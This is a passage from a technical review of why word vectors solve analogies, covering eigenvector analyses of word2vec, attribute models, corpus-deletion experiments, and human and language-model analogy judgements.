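The ratio condition may still be a good starting point if it is allowed to hold for only some neighbours. *Yesterday* probably occurs near *walked* more often than near *walk*, and near *accepted* more often than near *accept*, by a similar ratio. Thousands of verbs share such grammatical neighbours, so the inflection ratios could agree over a large part of the vocabulary. Far fewer words would distinguish every capital from its country by the same ratio, because much of what occurs near *Paris* but not near *France* is about Paris alone. None of the four groups tested this, though it only requires counting co-occurrences in a corpus.

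## Solvable models and corpora with the word pairs removed

The theorems about PMI describe vectors that reproduce the whole co-occurrence table, but vectors used in practice compress it into a few hundred numbers per word. Two studies from 2025 use models simple enough that these shorter vectors can be calculated exactly. Other researchers have deleted sentences from the text or invented a tiny corpus to find out which co-occurrences the analogies depend on.

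### Eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table

Suppose a language has only two kinds of word, male and female. Words of each kind occur near their own kind 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and near the other kind half as often.

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Female | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Multiplying this table by a pair of numbers means multiplying each row by the pair, entry by entry, and adding the products within each row. The pair (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and (1, −1) gives (1, −1). Each result is the original pair times a single number, 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. A list of numbers with this property is an eigenvector of the table, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. Most lists don't have this property; for example, (1, 0) gives (1.5, 0.5).

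Eigenvectors can supply the coordinates of word vectors, once each is scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The male words then get the vector (1, 0.71) and the female words (1, −0.71). The dot product of the male vector with itself is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and its dot product with the female vector is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as in the table. If each word gets only one number, the best choice is the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue. It gives 1 to both male and female words, so the difference between them is lost.

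A table for 10,000 words has 10,000 eigenvectors, but word vectors with 200 entries can keep only the 200 with the largest eigenvalues. A relation can therefore appear in the word vectors only if those 200 eigenvectors encode it.

### A simplified word2vec

Karkada and colleagues made three changes to skip-gram with negative sampling so that they could solve it exactly.

1. Every word has one vector instead of separate vectors for its roles as centre and neighbour.
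2. Near zero, the function log σ(x) is close to −ln 2 + x/2 − x²/8, and this simpler curve replaces it.
3. Every pair of words counts equally, whereas word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs.

Suppose that a pair occurs with probability p in the text and with probability n among the noise pairs. The best dot product x for this pair is the one that maximises

p (x/2 − x²/8) + n (−x/2 − x²/8),

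which is

x = (p − n) / [(p + n)/2].

So the target is the difference between the actual and expected frequencies, divided by their average. In the invented corpus of a million pairs, where we would expect king to appear with throne twice, the target compares with PMI as follows.

| Actual pairs | PMI | Target of the simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | −2 |
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
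| 3 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 1.81 |

The target and PMI are almost the same for pairs that occur about as often as chance would predict. However, the target always lies between −2 and 2, so pairs that never occur do not distort a least-squares fit. In a PMI table, those pairs have such extreme values that the fit uses most of its capacity on them.

With these changes, training becomes an ordinary least-squares fit to the table of targets, and the best d-dimensional vectors come from the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each word's vector is then a linear function of its row in the table, a property that Allen and Hospedales had to assume for word2vec.

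Karkada and colleagues also worked out the order in which the model learns. If the vectors start out very small, each eigenvector grows separately, slowly at first and then quickly, until it reaches full strength. This takes about (1/λ) ln(λ/s) units of time, where λ is the eigenvalue and s is the starting strength. With s = 0.001, an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 10 needs 0.92 units and one with an eigenvalue of 5 needs 1.70. The model therefore learns one direction after another, from the largest eigenvalue down, and stopping early has the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions. For random starting vectors, Karkada and colleagues drop some small terms without fully proving that they stay small, but the predicted curves closely matched training on real text.

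The training used two billion words of English Wikipedia, a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words, and vectors with 200 entries. The first direction the model learned had first names and surnames at one end, such as *jones* and *scott*, and seems to mark biographies. Words such as *government* and *council* were closest to the second direction, and *adjacent*, *located* and *road* to the third. By the hundredth, the closest words had no obvious theme.

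The table compares five sets of vectors on the Google set and on WordSim353, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The WordSim353 score is the rank correlation with the human ratings.

| Vectors | Google set (%) | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1 | 0.682 |
| Simplified model, calculated from the eigenvectors | 66.3 | 0.683 |
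| PMI with negative values set to zero, compressed | 50.6 | 0.690 |
| PMI, compressed | 8.4 | 0.221 |

The simplified model comes within three points of word2vec, and its vectors can be calculated in about ten minutes on a home computer. The PMI table with negative values set to zero does about as well on similarity but scores 17 points below word2vec on analogies. Vectors that group similar words equally well can therefore differ considerably on the analogy test.

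The scores are weak evidence about the geometry, because Karkada and colleagues excluded the three question words from the possible answers, as is usual. Their vocabulary also covers only 53 per cent of the analogy questions, presumably the easier ones with common words, and leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. The comparison between rows is still fair, since all five sets of vectors were tested on the same questions. The researchers tested only the version with one vector per word and did not compare it with GloVe.

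### When relation directions become usable

Because longer training and longer vectors are equivalent in this model, Karkada and colleagues could study how a relation develops by truncating long vectors to different lengths. For each relation in the Google set, they took about 30 offsets, computed their pairwise dot products, and calculated the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If all the offsets were parallel, only one eigenvalue would differ from zero. If they were unrelated, the eigenvalues would be spread out like those of a random matrix.

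Most eigenvalues followed the distribution expected from random numbers, but one was much larger. The average offset accounted for over 90 per cent of this largest eigenvalue in every relation. For pairs like *went* and *going*, the average offset was concentrated on a few of the early directions, many of them related to history or change over time.

Offsets don't have to be close to parallel to produce a large eigenvalue of this kind. Suppose 30 offsets have length 1 and the cosine between any two is 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees. The largest eigenvalue is then 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, and the other 29 are all 0.9. The result is therefore compatible with the small cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured.

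The large eigenvalue is also weak evidence about how the words are paired, because shuffling the partners within a relation leaves the average offset unchanged and so would hardly change the eigenvalue. Shuffling would probably make the random part grow, since mismatched words are further apart, but Karkada and colleagues did not run this control.

A relation's clarity is measured as the largest eigenvalue divided by the average of the nonzero ones, which gives 3.9 in the example. As the vectors gained dimensions, this ratio rose, because the early directions carry most of the relation, and then fell, because later directions added mostly noise. Relations with a higher peak ratio tended to have higher analogy scores. So a relation becomes usable once the model has learned the few directions that carry it, and further training makes it less clear.

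Yet the analogy score often stayed high after the ratio had fallen. For the question *France : Paris :: Japan : ?*, longer vectors put the result of the arithmetic further from *Tokyo* by cosine, but they also put it further from all the other words, so *Tokyo* was still the nearest word once the question words were excluded. With longer vectors, the average cosine between the result and the right answer fell sharply, while its ratio to the closest competitor's cosine remained roughly stable. This fits Schluter's finding that the longest GloVe vectors had the best usual score but the worst score when the question words were allowed as answers. Accuracy can therefore rise with vector length because competing words are further away, even if the parallelograms are no better.

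Schluter had also blamed normalisation for much of the usual score. Karkada and colleagues left the three question vectors at their natural lengths and got nearly identical accuracy. They attribute this to the lengths of their vectors, which vary too little to change the direction of the result much.

### Words as lists of attributes

The simplified word2vec models training and takes the co-occurrence table as given. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada, Bahri and Wyart ask what kind of language would produce a table with parallelograms in it. They borrow from psychology the idea that people describe a concept by listing its features. In their model, a word is a list of d attributes, such as royal or not royal and male or female, each coded as +1 or −1. Every possible combination is a word, so there are 2^d words.

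Each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. It has a strength s between 0 and 1. Two words that agree on the attribute occur together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that disagree occur together 1 − s times as often. (The full model also allows attributes with one rare value, since most words are not royal.) For two attributes with values a and b for one word and a′ and b′ for the other, the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence is

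M = (1 + s₁aa′)(1 + s₂bb′) = 1 + s₁aa′ + s₂bb′ + s₁s₂(ab)(a′b′).

Each of the four terms corresponds to one eigenvector. The first has the same value for every word, the next two encode royalty and gender, and the last encodes their product. Suppose, for illustration, that royalty has a strength of 0.64 and gender 0.36. The word vectors are then as follows.

| Word | Constant | Royal | Female | Product |
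|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.48 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

With only the first two columns, king and queen have the same vector, so no method could tell them apart. With the first three, king − man + woman is (1, 0.8, 0.6), which is exactly queen's vector. With the fourth column added, the two no longer match, because king − man + woman is −1.44 on that axis and queen is 0.48. The result is then 1.54 from king, 1.87 from woman and 1.92 from queen, so the arithmetic returns king, the nearest word.

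The logarithm removes the problem, because it turns the product of the two factors into a sum:

log M = log(1 + s₁aa′) + log(1 + s₂bb′).

Since aa′ is always +1 or −1, each logarithm equals a constant plus γaa′ (or γbb′ for gender), where γ = ½ ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. γ is 0.76 for royalty and 0.38 for gender. There is no term for the product of royalty and gender, so apart from the constant, which subtraction removes, the vectors have only two columns: queen is (0.87, 0.61), king is (0.87, −0.61), man is (−0.87, −0.61) and woman is (−0.87, 0.61). King − man + woman therefore equals queen exactly.

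The exact result is unsurprising because the ratio condition of Pennington and colleagues is built into the model. A word's gender changes the frequency of *he* by the same factor whatever its other attributes are. The model adds an account of how many eigenvectors are needed, in which order the relations appear, and how much disorder they can withstand.

### Dimension, noise and missing words

In simulations with eight attributes, and so 256 words, the logarithm table gave a perfect analogy score once the vectors had eight entries. When the attribute strengths were almost equal, the raw table also gave a perfect score whenever the vectors included a complete group of eigenvectors, such as all those for single attributes or all those for products of two. When the strengths varied widely, some products of two strong attributes had larger eigenvalues than some weak attributes, so the groups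 mixed and accuracy fell as the vectors got longer.

The raw table does better with eight attributes than in the two-attribute example because words that differ in gender then also differ on the products of gender with every other attribute. If all the strengths are 0.5 and the vectors include the single attributes and their pairwise products, the result of the arithmetic is at distance 2.0 from queen and 3.0 from king. Queen is now the nearest word, although the error remains.

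Korchinski and colleagues found the same difference in Wikipedia. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, vectors from the logarithm table scored higher on the Google set than vectors from the raw table, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions increased.

The effect of noise was tested by multiplying every entry of the simulated table by a random factor. The logarithm table could still give excellent accuracy when the logarithms of these factors had a standard deviation of about 1, which typically means a factor of nearly 3 in either direction. The attributes survive because their eigenvalues grow with the number of words, while the largest eigenvalue of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. With 256 words and a strength of 0.5, an attribute has an eigenvalue of about 141, compared with about 32 for the largest noise eigenvalue at that standard deviation.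 Accuracy falls again once the vectors have enough dimensions to include many noisy eigenvectors.

This argument, like the regression argument of Arora and colleagues, requires errors to be independent from one pair of words to the next. A group of related errors, such as those the rock band causes for *queen*, can form its own eigenvector.

The assumption that every combination of attributes is a word is clearly false, so the researchers also deleted words at random. With twelve attributes and 4,096 possible words, they kept 15 per cent of the words, which removes about 98 per cent of the table. Accuracy remained excellent for vectors with at least twelve entries, even with noise added. This result depends on having many more words than attributes. The researchers also analysed a version in which an attribute can be neutral, so that *table* is neither male nor female. The contrast between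 male and female remained, with the same eigenvalue.

Korchinski and colleagues name two important omissions from the model. Words like *bank* have several meanings, so one set of neighbours mixes several lists of attributes. Attributes can also form hierarchies, in which some make sense only for words that already have another. Without noise, the model predicts offsets with a cosine of 1, and in simulations it can still give the right answer when the offsets are noisy. Korchinski and colleagues do not report how parallel the noisy offsets remain, so it is unclear whether the model can produce the cosines of 0.03 to 0.3 found in real vectors.

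Korchinski and colleagues' accuracy formula picks the nearest word in the whole vocabulary by straight-line distance, without excluding the question words. This makes no difference for the logarithm table without noise, since the right answer lies exactly at the result. It can change the answer for the raw table: in the two-attribute example, the nearest word is king, but queen would win if the question words were excluded. It matters a great deal for Wikipedia, and there the formula may not show how the scores were computed, because researchers often exclude the question words in their code without mentioning it in the description. Karkada, who worked on both studies, excluded them in the other one. The Wikipedia scores are evidence for the nearest-word claim only if they were computed exactly as the formula states.

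### Analogies from counts and from 24 sentences

Raw counts and their logarithms also give different results in *Distributional hypothesis as isomorphism between word-word co-occurrence and analogical parallelograms*, in which Torii, Maeda and Hidaka (2024) set out to show that the parallelograms are in the text and not in the training method. They counted how often words occur within five places of each other in 2.9 billion words of Wikipedia. They kept the 905 words of the Google set and the 1,000 or 10,000 words that occur most often with them, giving vocabularies of 1,487 and 10,072 words. The scores below are percentages on the Google set, with the question words excluded.

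| Vectors | 1,487 words | 10,072 words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | under 6 | under 5 |
| Logarithms of the counts, compressed to 300 entries | 61 | 50 |
| PMI with negative values set to zero | 54 | 54 |
| The same, compressed to 300 entries | 55 | 51 |
| word2vec on text simulated from the counts | 38 | 40 |
| word2vec on the counts, without negative sampling | 56–60 | 59 |
| word2vec on the full Wikipedia text | 75 | 69 |

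The raw counts were almost useless, even though most words in the vocabulary were answers to some question. Very common neighbours such as *the* dominate the raw vectors, and taking logarithms reduces their influence. Torii and colleagues conclude that analogies do not require negative sampling, since a word2vec model that computes the full probabilities does well without it. Ordinary word2vec trained on the whole text still scored highest. The researchers suspect that its larger vocabulary is the main reason but could not test this.

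They then built a corpus of 24 three-word sentences, such as "king live palace", to find out what a text needs in order to produce parallelograms. The eight subjects are *king*, *queen*, *man*, *woman* and their plurals. Each occurs in three sentences, one that depends on its sex, one on its royalty and one on its number. For example, male subjects wear a tie and female subjects wear a dress.

When all 24 sentences were equally common, the count vectors of the eight subjects formed the corners of a box (a parallelepiped), in which each of the three relations is a constant offset. When Torii and colleagues gave the sentences random frequencies, the vectors no longer formed a box, although every word still appeared with the same words.

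They also proved exactly which frequencies produce a box. The 24 sentences fall into six groups of four, one group for each object, and the sentences within a group must be equally frequent. The column for *tie* shows why. In that column, king minus queen is the frequency of "king wear tie", since the queen never wears one, and man minus woman is the frequency of "man wear tie". The two offsets match only if these frequencies are equal.

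No natural text meets this condition, because *man* is far more common than *king*. The theorem is about raw counts. The ratio condition is looser, because it allows words to differ in frequency as long as the proportions agree. This difference may be one reason the raw counts from Wikipedia did so badly. As evidence from natural text, Torii and colleagues plot eight family words that roughly form a box when projected onto two dimensions. They claim only that such a box exists, and Schluter's warning about flattened plots applies here too.

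In the toy corpus, *king* and *queen* never occur in the same sentence. Their offset comes entirely from the other words around them.

### Deleting the sentences that contain both words

In natural text, a program might learn the relation between capitals and countries from the many sentences in which pairs such as Lisbon and Portugal occur together. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* by deleting such sentences. Their main corpus was UMBC, three billion words of web text. They set aside a fifth of its sentences and trained on the rest, about 106 million. For each relation, they made four altered versions of the corpus.

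- Removal: delete every sentence that contains both words of any pair in the relation, such as *Lisbon* and *Portugal*.
- Replacement: do the same, but add two sentences from the reserved fifth for each deleted one. Each new sentence contains one of the two words, so the words stay about as frequent as before.
- Strict removal: delete every sentence that contains any two words from the relation's vocabulary, including *Lisbon* and *Madrid*.
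- Strict replacement: delete the same sentences and add replacements.

They trained new 300-dimensional vectors on each version, mostly with the continuous bag-of-words model, and tested them on the relation whose examples were missing. They trained 184 models in all, which took 83 days of computing, and tested only semantic relations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the Google set, again with the question words excluded.

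| Relation | Original | Removal | Replacement | Strict removal | Strict replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 61.7 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| All capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Currency | 8.7 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| City in state | 14.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Man–woman | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Nationality adjective | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
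| Average | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |

On BATS, the average over 20 relations fell from 18.3 to 16.4 per cent with replacement and to 16.0 with strict replacement. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the examples of a relation are not the main source of the regularity.

The averages support their conclusion, but they call the loss marginal, which understates it for some relations. The vectors lost about a third of their accuracy on the full list of capitals and almost half on cities and states. On Wikipedia, skip-gram lost more than continuous bag-of-words. Simple removal lowered skip-gram's average on the Google set from 60.0 to 48.2 per cent and its score on all capitals from 70.0 to 44.6 per cent.

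Some of the larger losses came mainly from having less training text. Strict removal lowered the score for people and their occupations, such as *Plato : philosopher*, from 45.1 to 12.0 per cent, but strict replacement lowered it only to 34.9. Strict removal had deleted more than a million sentences for this relation, which left much less text for training the names' vectors. For one group of opposites, such as *before : after*, strict replacement raised the score from 27.6 to 35.1 per cent, which Chiang and colleagues do not explain.

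In a typical mistake, the vectors trained with the word pairs removed completed *Australia : Canberra :: Spain : ?* with *Barcelona*, then *Valencia*, and ranked *Madrid* fifth. They still encoded which cities are Spanish but had lost some of the information about which one is the capital. Sentences that mention both Madrid and Spain are probably more likely than others to contain *capital* or *government*, so deleting them may remove more than the co-occurrence of the two names.

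### Why the analogies survive

Korchinski and colleagues attribute the survival of the analogies to the size of the co-occurrence table. In their model with eight attributes, 128 pairs of words differ only in gender. Each pair has two entries, one for each order, so deleting their co-occurrences changes 256 of the table's 65,536 entries, or 0.4 per cent. This change is too small to disturb the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so every word keeps nearly the same vector. King's position depends on its co-occurrence with all 256 words, of which queen is only one.

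They checked this in Wikipedia by setting the entries for the analogy pairs to zero and leaving the rest of the table alone. Accuracy barely changed, even when they removed the pairs for all relations at once. Chiang and colleagues had deleted whole sentences, which also changed the entries for the other words in them. That may be why accuracy fell further in their earlier experiment.

The explanation holds exactly only for very large vocabularies, and it treats all words alike. In the UMBC corpus, words from the full list of capitals typically occur about 4,300 times, and family words about 58,000 times. A rare word has few neighbours, so losing one of its most frequent ones could shift its vector more. This fits the large loss for capitals and the smaller losses for family words and nationalities. It does not fit the currency words, which were the rarest but lost only a fifth of their accuracy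 with replacement. Within each relation, word frequency also correlated only weakly with the loss.

The deletions create a problem for two of the earlier theorems. The csPMI of a pair depends on how often its two words occur together, and it is minus infinity if they never do. After the deletions, this is true of every pair in the relation except any that appear in the replacement sentences, so the theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues can't explain why the offsets should still match. Strict removal also deletes every sentence with both *king* and *woman*, which leaves the paraphrase errors of Allen and Hospedales undefined. The vectors still answered 69.8 per cent of the man–woman questions. The deletions don't cause this problem for the ratio condition, because it concerns how often *king* and *queen* occur near all the other words.

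How much geometry survived is harder to say, because scores with the question words excluded also depend on within-pair similarity, which may survive the deletions even if the directions of the offsets do not. *Lisbon* and *Portugal* can remain close to each other without ever sharing a sentence, since both occur near *Portuguese* and *Porto*. If so, a rule that uses only the neighbours of b would also keep much of its accuracy, and the surviving score would be evidence of within-pair similarity. Chiang and colleagues did not test such a baseline. Their evidence about directions is a pair of two-dimensional plots of countries and capitals, which look alike before and after the deletions. Measuring the pairing consistency of the offsets before and after would show how much geometry survived, and it would need only the vectors they already had.

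## Human analogies and the parallelogram

The parallelogram was proposed as a model of human reasoning forty years before Mikolov and colleagues applied it to word vectors. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people hold concepts in memory as points in a space. To solve an analogy, people treat the three given concepts as corners of a parallelogram and look for the concept nearest the fourth. Psychologists have since tested the theory on people, and more recently with the vectors that word2vec and GloVe learn from text.

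### Thirty mammals in three dimensions

Rumelhart and Abrahamson took their space from the psychologist Nancy Henley. She had asked people to rate the difference between each pair of 30 common mammals from 0 to 10. A computer program then placed the mammals so that the distances between them matched the ratings as well as possible. Three dimensions gave a reasonable fit, and they roughly represent size, ferocity and resemblance to humans.

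The theory computes the same point as 3CosAdd, b + a* − a, but measures straight-line distance from it. It also predicts how often people will choose each of the available answers. If the answers lie at distances d₁ to d_n from the point, the probability of choosing answer i is

p_i = e^(−αd_i) / (e^(−αd₁) + … + e^(−αd_n)),

where α, estimated from the data, determines how quickly an answer loses appeal with distance.

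In the first experiment, 35 students answered 30 questions such as *rat : pig :: goat : ?* by ranking four animals. For this question, the predicted order was cow, sheep, rabbit, chimpanzee. Across all the questions, the animal closest to the computed point got 70.9 per cent of the first choices, and the furthest got less than 5 per cent. With α set to 2.9, the predicted and actual numbers of students choosing each animal correlated at 0.933.

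Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not compare their rule with one that ignores the example pair. Cows and sheep also resemble goats more than rabbits or chimpanzees do, so students who considered only similarity to a goat might have given much the same ranking.

Their second experiment is better evidence that the example pair matters. It used pairs of questions that lead to almost the same point, such as *gorilla : deer :: bear : ?* and *beaver : sheep :: dog : ?*. The theory predicts that people will choose the same animals for both, whereas someone looking only for an animal like a bear or a dog would probably choose differently. The choices were similar overall, but the differences were larger than chance would explain (χ² = 109.7 with 60 degrees of freedom). Much of the excess came from two comparisons. Without them χ² falls to about 70.5 with 54 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would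 produce a value that high about once in 15 times. (The paper prints 84.0, which leaves out only the larger of the two.)

In the third experiment, 25 people learned about three invented animals, called BOF, DAX and ZUK, only from analogies. The BOF's position in the space was between the elephant and the camel, and several people described it as the size of a camel. Afterwards, people's ratings of how different each invented animal was from the real ones correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances in the space, about as strongly as for real animals.

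Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not claim that their theory was general. It suited concepts that differ along the same few dimensions, and they asked where the word *animal* would go among the mammals. Larkey and Love (2003) describe a related problem. A car and a motorcycle differ along a shared dimension, their number of wheels, but they also differ in that only the car has seat belts. A single set of coordinates does not distinguish these two kinds of difference.

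### Order effects and inconsistent triads

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned whether distances can represent similarity. A distance is the same in both directions, but people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if x is close to y and y is close to z, x cannot be very far from z. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. Tversky considered this second argument weaker, because similarity ratings do not directly give distances that can be added. He proposed describing things as sets of features instead. Similarity then increases with the features two things share and decreases with the features only one of them has, and the two sets of unshared features can have different weights.

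The same objections might apply to similarity between relations. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, and the angles between offsets obey the triangle inequality. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, tested whether people's judgements have these properties.

Chen and colleagues had about 50 people rate each of 500 comparisons between word pairs in each order, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.76 when people saw *angry : smile* before *exhausted : run*, and 2.36 when they saw them in the opposite order. They suggest that the first pair determines which relation people look for. People who see *angry : smile* first may reason that anger puts people off smiling, as exhaustion puts them off running. Those who see *exhausted : run* first may think that running causes exhaustion, and smiling doesn't cause anger.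 The order made a significant difference in 77 comparisons (75 in the journal version of the study), where chance alone would produce about 25, so it probably matters for only about one comparison in ten.

To test the triangle inequality, the researchers wrote 12 triads of word pairs that they expected to violate it. *Nurse : patient* and *mother : baby* make a good analogy (average rating 5.55), and so do *mother : baby* and *frog : tadpole* (6.35), but *nurse : patient* and *frog : tadpole* do not (2.45). In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths added a numerical test. They rescaled each rating to a similarity s between 0 and 1, then converted it to a distance d using a standard psychological law, s = e^(−d). In this example, the two short distances are 0.28 and 0.11, and the third is 1.42, which is greater than their sum of 0.39. Nine of the 12 triads clearly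 violated the inequality.

This result depends on the rule for turning ratings into distances. Two typical inflection offsets are about 73 degrees apart, and if two pairs of offsets are each at that angle, the third pair can be up to 146 degrees apart. The geometry therefore allows two good analogies and a bad third, as long as people give high ratings to offsets that are only weakly aligned. Even so, the word2vec and GloVe vectors did not match the ratings, because their cosines were not significantly lower for the bad analogies than for the good ones. The order effects are harder to explain away, since no symmetric measure can produce them.

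Peterson and colleagues blame the use of one fixed offset per word pair. A mother is both her baby's carer and its parent. A person can focus on either relation, but the offset combines them. The researchers leave open the possibility that context-dependent vectors would avoid the problem.

### Relations that match people's ratings

Most of the ratings that Chen and colleagues collected were for ten kinds of relation from the SemEval test. For each kind, they took 30 word pairs and asked people how similar the relations were in every combination of two pairs, a total of 435 comparisons. They added 1,850 comparisons between pairs from different kinds of relation. After exclusions, 665 participants remained, and each comparison had at least ten ratings. The researchers then correlated the ratings with the cosines between the pairs' offsets.

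The cosine matched people's ratings best for pairs like *farmer : tractor*, in which someone uses an instrument. It failed completely for three relations:

- similar words, such as *car : auto*
- contrasts, such as *old : young*
- things and qualities they lack, such as *fire : cold*

The first two failures are unsurprising because those pairs are reversible, like the synonyms in BATS. Chen and colleagues suggest that a short offset is a better sign of similar meaning than an offset in a particular direction.

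Peterson and colleagues also tried the straight-line distance between offsets, which depends on their length as well as their direction. This worked very well for relations of place and time, such as *library : book*. It also improved the results for relations of contrast and of lacking a quality, though both remained below most other relations. Differences in how consistently people rated the relations did not explain the pattern. Peterson and colleagues conclude that different relations may need different geometric rules, which would have to be learned as well as the vectors. This conclusion is consistent with the recoverability claim, but not with the idea that one simple operation works for every relation.

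### Predicting people's answers

Peterson and colleagues also asked people to complete analogies in their own words. They collected about 30 answers to each of 858 questions, such as *answer : riddle :: key : ?*, and on average about half the people gave the most common answer. They compared three rules by how highly each ranked people's answers among all words in the vocabulary.

- The parallelogram rule ranks words by their cosine with b + a* − a.
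- The similarity rule ranks them by their cosine with b, the third word, like Linzen's ONLY-B baseline.
- The nearest-neighbour rule, which Sadler and Shoben proposed in 1993, looks near b if a is closer to a* than to b, and near a* otherwise.

The nearest-neighbour rule makes geometric sense because opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal length. If a is close to a*, the answer should be just as close to b.

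Ranking answers by their similarity to the third word did slightly better than the parallelogram rule. Where the two rules ranked an answer differently, the similarity rule ranked it higher in 53.9 per cent of cases with word2vec and 56.8 per cent with GloVe. The parallelogram rule did slightly better on the most common answer to each question, but the difference was not significant.

Peterson and colleagues thought that people who feel rushed or confused may fall back on similarity because it is easier to judge than a relation. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) pursued this idea in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. If people are not very good at producing analogies, their answers are a poor test of what makes an analogy good. Language models do not get tired or hurried, so the researchers gave six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1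 and Google's Gemma-3-27B, 846 of the same questions. Each model answered every question 40 times, in four wordings.

They tested all three rules with GloVe vectors for 2.2 million words. The table shows the percentage of answers that each rule ranked in the top 0.1 per cent of the vocabulary (about 2,200 words).

| Rule | People's answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 78 | 86 |
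| Similarity to the third word | 84 | 89 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80 | 85 |

All three rules predicted the models' answers better than people's. Similarity still predicted the models' answers best, so haste and confusion can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that good answers are usually close to the third word, as queen is to king, so choosing a nearby word is a sensible fallback when the relation is unclear.

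Measuring by average rank also favours similarity, because the average depends heavily on a few extreme misses. If a rule ranks 99 answers tenth and one answer millionth, its average rank is about 10,000. In this study, the parallelogram ranked people's answers an average of 27,264 places lower than similarity did, and the models' answers 13,355 places lower. But 1 per cent of the answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average rank for people and 80 per cent of it for the models. Among the first 30 or so words in the ranking, the parallelogram found more of people's answers than similarity did.

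### Judging which answers are good

Liu and colleagues then recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 completed analogies. Each person scored, from 1 to 7, how similar the relation in the second pair was to the relation in the first. On average, answers from five of the six models got higher ratings than people's answers, but by at most 0.18 points. Some answers that no person had given received high ratings. For *enigma : puzzlement :: explosion : ?*, the models' *shock* scored 6.38, while the best human answer, *chaos*, scored 5.62.

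To find out what the better answers had in common, the researchers compared the models' and people's answers to each question. They measured alignment with the parallelogram as

cos(a* − a, b* − b),

which is the formula of PairDirection, the rule that did best on SemEval. Questions on which the models' answers were better aligned than people's also tended to be questions on which the models had the higher ratings. The standardised coefficient was 0.205, which means that an increase of one standard deviation in the models' lead in alignment went with an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation in their lead in ratings, with the other factors held constant. Similarity to the third word had a coefficient of −0.097, so answers closer to the third word than people's were, if anything, rated slightly worse. Rarer words got higher ratings, with a coefficient of −0.192 for word frequency.

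So similarity better predicts which answers people give, while the parallelogram better predicts which answers they consider good. This is evidence for the parallelogram as a rule for judging analogies, but such a rule can work even if the vectors are far from forming parallelograms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three possible answers have offsets whose cosines with the example pair's offset are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The rule ranks them clearly, although even the best offset is 73 degrees away from the example's. If the offsets are equally long, the arithmetic lands closer to b than to any of the three answers. The ratings therefore support the idea that offset directions carry information about relations, but they don't support the nearest-word claim or show that the offsets are close to parallel.

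The correlation between alignment and individual ratings was also weak, at 0.19, so alignment accounts for under 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

The ratings are an imperfect standard. For *diary : person :: biography : ?*, people preferred *author* to *subject*, though a diary is both by and about a person. For *sing : dirge :: cook : ?*, they preferred *meal* to *feast*, though a dirge is a particular kind of song and a feast is a particular kind of meal. Liu and colleagues think people favour the most obvious reading of a relation, and that the ratings are therefore too low for some of the models' answers.

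The models did better mainly because they gave fewer bad answers. On average, the most common answer made up 85 per cent of a model's answers but 64 per cent of people's, and people's less common answers were often weaker. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, no model was significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B were slightly worse. The sampling settings for the four open models cut off the least likely words, which contributed to the difference. But alignment still predicted which of the two answers people rated higher (coefficient 0.189), so its effect does not depend on people's weaker answers.

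### The models' own vectors and a retrained GloVe

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models answer better because their internal vectors form better parallelograms than GloVe's. They used the four open models, whose internal vectors they could read. They extracted a vector for each word from every fourth layer, presenting the word either alone or within the analogy, and calculated alignment as before. With words presented alone, the coefficient for predicting ratings was 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three models, compared with 0.193 for GloVe. The vectors predicted ratings even less well when the words were presented within the analogy.

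The researchers conclude that a model can produce answers that fit the parallelogram in GloVe without using one internally. The figures combine all the sampled layers, so they may understate what a single layer can do, although Liu and colleagues report that GloVe did consistently better. The internal vectors may also encode relations in a way that a cosine between offsets doesn't detect.

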